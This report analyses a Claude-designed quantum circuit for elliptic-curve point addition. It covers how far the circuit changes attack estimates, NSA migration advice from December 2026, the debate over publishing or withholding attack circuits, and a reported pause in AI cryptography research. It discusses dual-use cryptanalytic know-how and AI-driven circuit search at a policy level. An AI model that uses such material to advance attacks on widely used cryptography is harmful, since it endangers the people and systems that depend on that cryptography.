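Anthropic's post concludes that practical quantum computers "could arrive sooner than previously anticipated". This conclusion covers all eight tasks and is reasonable for most of them. If a useful chemistry calculation uses most of its resources in a routine that now needs fewer gates and qubits, a smaller machine can run it, and engineers will probably build that machine first. The inference is weaker for attacks on elliptic curves, because Google's and Schrottenloher's circuits already used fewer gates than the new one, and the contest's 893-qubit entry appears to use fewer gates and fewer qubits. The new circuit brings forward an attack only if it leads to something better than these.

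Claude's circuit doesn't reduce the gate count of the whole attack that Google announced in March, before the Luo design existed in its present form. Google's attack uses about a twentieth of the Luo design's gates. The headline of Antipov's article, which says that Claude reduced the resources needed to break cryptography by a factor of 17, is therefore wrong about the attack as a whole, because an attacker would start from the most efficient known circuit and not from the Luo design. The article itself attributes the factor to the gate count of one variant of the circuit and adds that the hardware problems remain.

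林's account of the work as circuit design and resource estimation fits the evidence best. Fewer headlines described it that way, perhaps because it is the least exciting account.

Guang and colleagues cite the Claude paper, but they built their attack on a point addition from the ecdsa.fail leaderboard because they wanted a low volume, and the contest's entries had much lower volumes than Claude's circuit. Their choice is weak evidence about the merit of Claude's inversion method, which others could still improve or combine with better arithmetic. Gidney argues that such progress spreads, because circuits for elliptic curves use the same adders, multipliers and lookups as other circuits. The most lasting effect of Claude's work on attack estimates may come through designs that borrow its method of clearing branch history, but no such design has appeared so far.

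Marin Ivezic, who writes PostQuantum, argued in July that security teams should schedule the replacement of elliptic-curve cryptography according to how long data must stay secret, how long the replacement takes, and which deadlines already apply, rather than forecasts of when an attack will become possible. A better circuit changes none of those three factors. Ivezic founded a consulting firm that helps organizations prepare for quantum attacks and so has an interest in early action, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular forecast. An organization that needs ten years to replace its systems can't wait, whether a machine capable of the attack is estimated to be eight or nine years away.

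### Migration advice in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Its advisory addresses the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, the government networks that carry classified and other sensitive information. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the advisory came a month before a deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's set of approved quantum-resistant algorithms. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for these systems generally has to support these algorithms.

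The NSA's reasons for urging a faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption do not depend on the exact computing resources an attack would need. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Traffic recorded now is already at risk because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could later decrypt it if elliptic curves protected the keys. Such a computer could also forge new signatures, but it couldn't undo a log-in or software update that someone verified years earlier.

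The advisory also refers to AI. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that frontier AI companies had told the government of discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*, writes that the NSA did not name the companies or the systems. The evidence suggests that the Claude circuit was not one of these discoveries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings, whereas the circuit had been public since October. No official body appears to have cited the circuit in migration advice.

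EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) also mentions a calmer joint statement from that week, which described recent AI advances as no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. This is compatible with the NSA's advice, because replacing cryptography takes years and can be urgent before any attack is practical.

A different result from Anthropic has complicated the advice. On 30 November the company published a quantum attack on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several schemes meant to replace elliptic curves rely on these problems being hard. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explains that the attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time, so in theory the problems are no longer hard for quantum computers. But the fixed overhead is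 so large that the attack would be impractical even on a machine able to run Shor's algorithm. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards, and that Anthropic sees no real-world risk to today's security.

Replacing elliptic curves with the lattice standards still makes sense after the lattice result, because Shor's algorithm breaks elliptic curves with tens of millions of Toffoli gates in the best current designs, and nobody has a practical attack on the lattice standards. But the lattice result does make it risky to install a replacement and assume that it will last. Otto's report on the NSA advisory describes agility, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding a system, as the real measure of readiness.

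Agility is hardest for cryptocurrencies. A government can set a purchasing deadline, but Bitcoin and Ethereum have no owner who can order a change. Their users would have to agree on new signature schemes and address formats, and then move their money. PostQuantum expects this to take far longer than the few months teams now take to improve their circuits, and regards governance as the bottleneck.

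## Should circuits like this one be published?

Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet still depend on the elliptic curves that circuits like this one are designed to help attack. Four groups had to decide whether to publish such a circuit in 2026, and they did not agree. The case for publishing the Claude circuit is fairly strong, because designs with lower gate counts were already public and no existing machine can run any of these circuits. The decision would be harder for a circuit that was clearly better than every public design.

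### Four choices

Google's quantum researchers used to publish their attack circuits in full, including those for 2,048-bit RSA. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues released their estimates for 256-bit curves but withheld the circuits, because hostile groups might use the details. Instead they published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a circuit's size and test results without revealing the circuit. The program behind the proof had flaws, which Google has since fixed. Babbush and Neven explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) that Google had spoken to the US government before the release, and they urged other research teams to follow the same approach.

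The reasoning comes from software security, where someone who finds a bug usually tells the software's maker privately and waits a few months before publishing, to leave time for a fix. Researchers often wait longer when the flaw is in hardware or a technical standard, and Babbush and colleagues put elliptic curves in that category. They still published their estimates because people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may delay replacing their systems. They also wanted outsiders to be able to check the figures, since an alarming number without evidence can itself damage confidence in a cryptocurrency.

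Schrottenloher published a full design two months later. The paper explains how the circuits work and comes with code, so that others can reproduce the result, as had been normal in the field. It treats the debate over Google's decision as out of scope.

The organizers of ecdsa.fail went further and invited the public to improve such circuits. The contest is named after ECDSA, the signature scheme that Bitcoin uses. It seems to have grown out of an experiment described by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. In a weekend, two students on the team of EigenCloud founder Sreeram Kannan, one an undergraduate and the other 18, used AI agents to get about 80 percent of the way to Google's withheld result. Kannan then opened a public challenge for other people and their agents.

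At least one person may have taken part in both approaches. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* lists a J. Drake in its references as an author of the contest paper. This is probably Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who also co-wrote the white paper that withheld Google's circuits.

Gu and colleagues released their paper, circuits, code and test rules. In the abstract, they place the elliptic-curve task under number theory and describe the result as an advance in modular inversion, without mentioning cryptography, Bitcoin or misuse. Anthropic likewise introduced the eight tasks as coming from chemistry, optimization, physics simulation and number theory. Antipov's headline, in contrast, presented the same work as reducing the resources needed to break cryptography.

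The abstract's description of the circuit as number theory is accurate, and most of the eight tasks have nothing to do with breaking codes, but the description leaves out the application that makes the circuit sensitive. Babbush and colleagues complain that quantum researchers admire clever attack algorithms but treat their consequences as taboo, and that complaint could apply here. Abstracts are short, though, so the omission doesn't show that the researchers never considered the risk.

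### How long a withheld circuit stays secret

The strongest criticism of Google's approach comes from Gidney, one of the people who tried it. In a blog post on the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, he recalled finding the improved point addition about a year earlier and intending to publish it as usual, but this time there were objections. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and the group didn't expect the secret to last the year.

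One reason was that Google had already published an important part of the method. Four months before the white paper, the group had described a way to multiply with fewer qubits. The description appeared in a paper on decoded quantum interferometry, an optimization algorithm for which Claude later designed a decoder. Most of the gates in point addition are used for a similar kind of multiplication. According to Gidney, Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and worked out the rest.

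To explain what the proof showed, Babbush and colleagues also had to disclose that their circuit performs point addition with ordinary reversible logic and uses tables to handle several bits of the key at a time. They considered neither fact surprising, but Schrottenloher could tell from the two together that Google had used the standard form of Shor's algorithm and not one of the compressed versions that save qubits by using far more gates.

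Gidney doubts that such secrets would last even without these clues, for three reasons. Announcing that a secret circuit exists attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, since nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. And a proof identifies the people who know the secret, which could put them in danger once a machine can run the circuit. Gidney concludes that researchers "should just publish openly".

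This is a single case, and the circuit was unusually easy to work out because most of the clues were in Google's own papers. A group that had published less might have kept its circuit secret for longer. Gidney's dates also suggest that saying nothing protects a circuit better than publishing a proof. Nobody published a match in the roughly ten months when the method was unknown outside the group, but Schrottenloher published one within two months of the announcement.

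Saying nothing also had a disadvantage, because it left everyone else planning with estimates that were far too high during those ten months. Gidney puts the improvement at about a factor of ten. The group could not correct the estimates without revealing to competitors that a much better circuit was possible. Withholding the design did little to solve this problem, because the estimate alone was enough to start people looking for the circuit.

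### What defenders and attackers gain

Many defenders need only a trustworthy figure for the circuit's size. A bank deciding when to replace its cryptography doesn't need to know how a circuit clears its temporary qubits, and the zero-knowledge proof was meant to give it the size without the design. But a proof shows only that one circuit of a certain size exists, so the full design is more useful to people who want to know how much further that size might fall. They can see which parts are wasteful and might soon improve.

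More precise estimates may not change many plans, however. A reduction of a few hundred qubits makes little difference to organizations that schedule their migration by how long their data must stay secret, as PostQuantum advises. Estimates matter more for persuading people who would otherwise wait. Babbush and colleagues had the cryptocurrency community particularly in mind, because its members have to agree before anything changes.

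Attackers can't run the circuit today, but the usual argument against publishing it is that a 2026 design will still work when a large enough machine exists, and some systems will still use elliptic curves then. According to Gidney, one objection was that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not switch in time. Gidney thinks a machine capable of the attack is unlikely within years but puts the chance above 10 percent, which is enough for anyone responsible for security to take seriously.

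Some vulnerable bitcoins may never be moved to safer addresses, because their owners may have died or lost their keys. Babbush and colleagues estimate that an early type of Bitcoin script protects more than 1.7 million bitcoins, and that the dormant coins open to quantum attack could total 2.3 million. The network could agree to destroy these coins, but that would be contentious. The comparison with software bugs is weak here, because a software embargo ends when a fix is ready. There may never be a fix for these coins, so a researcher who waits until every coin is safe might never publish a circuit.

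Withholding a circuit also seems unlikely to stop a capable attacker. A group that can build and operate a machine with hundreds of thousands of physical qubits can presumably hire people to design circuits for it. A published design would save that group some months of work, which is little compared with the effort of building the machine. The saving is even smaller when similar designs are already public, as several were by October.

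This is the main reason to think that publishing the Claude circuit did little harm. If its new inversion method eventually leads to something better, defenders can follow that progress too, because Gu and colleagues published the method.

### What automated search changes

Designing these circuits takes less skill than it used to. Khattar and colleagues report that most people in the ecdsa.fail contest had no background in quantum computing. When each improvement took a specialist months, only a few groups could produce one, and they could at least discuss whether to publish. It is much harder to keep new circuits unpublished if anyone with an AI agent can produce one in a weekend.

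Google's researchers seem to regard this mostly as an opportunity. Their own Kaggle competition is also open to beginners but contains no code-breaking problems, so it doesn't set people to work directly on attacks. The resulting techniques could still be used in attack circuits, which use the same arithmetic parts, as Gidney pointed out. The free software that Khattar and colleagues released with the competition includes a library of such parts.

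Automated search also weakens the case for withholding a finished circuit, because other people can run a similar search. They mainly need a capable model and a fast, reliable evaluator. Google withheld its circuits, but it had to publish its simulator so that outsiders could check the zero-knowledge proof. The simulator was also the tool that most helped people search for new circuits, and the contest's organizers then built their competition around it. Gu and colleagues released an evaluator too, and 林 treats the public tasks as a practical way for researchers and teachers to examine an AI result. Someone could also use the same files to continue the search.

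Someone who worries about automated search therefore has more reason to restrict what models will do than to hide individual designs. In December 2026 the US government and the AI companies were discussing such restrictions, though for a different sort of discovery.

### The cryptography pause of December 2026

On 3 December The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). A Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added Google. Its two unnamed sources said Google had almost stopped such work in November, and one said Anthropic had been holding back since October. Both also said the NSA was considering further rules, including security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial users can do, and first access for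 the agency to significant findings. It was unclear whether these would become formal requirements.

Accounts of the pause differ. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) confirms that the administration asked the companies to pause but says it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

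None of these accounts connects the findings or the NSA's request with quantum circuits for elliptic curves, and the timing does not show a connection either. Anthropic published the circuit in October, the month its reported pause began, but it also published its quantum attack on lattice problems on 30 November, so the pause did not block every release of work on quantum attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI also say that the new weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers.

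The Claude circuit and the December findings pose different risks. Shor's algorithm has been public since 1994, and a better circuit only reduces the resources the algorithm would need on a machine that nobody has built. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken any encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they mean ordinary computers, the main argument for publishing the circuit, that nobody can run it yet, may not apply to the December findings. Anthropic can therefore consistently publish the circuit and withhold the findings.

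Anthropic has not published a general rule, but it seems to release results that nobody can exploit soon and to hold back those that might endanger existing systems. In July, for example, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

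Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a winner of the Turing Award, accepts caution about what researchers disclose but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes cooperation with security agencies and calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use. But she argues that cryptography is trustworthy because people have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that no country or small group of companies can keep mathematical discoveries to itself. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

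Her article is about the December discoveries and the lattice attack, not circuits for elliptic curves. Her distinction could support a delay in publishing such a circuit, since elliptic curves are widely used, but it would not support a ban on searching for one.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that under the proposed rules, foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. An unnamed source in the same story said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and bar them from their own results. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it, Geo News reports. Altman's argument is about code-breaking in general and would be easier to apply to a handful of large laboratories than to a public contest with more than 100 participants.

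Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They have not said whether these safeguards cover quantum circuits. If they do, outside researchers may find it harder to repeat Gu and colleagues' search with newer models from these companies, although they could still test the circuits already public.
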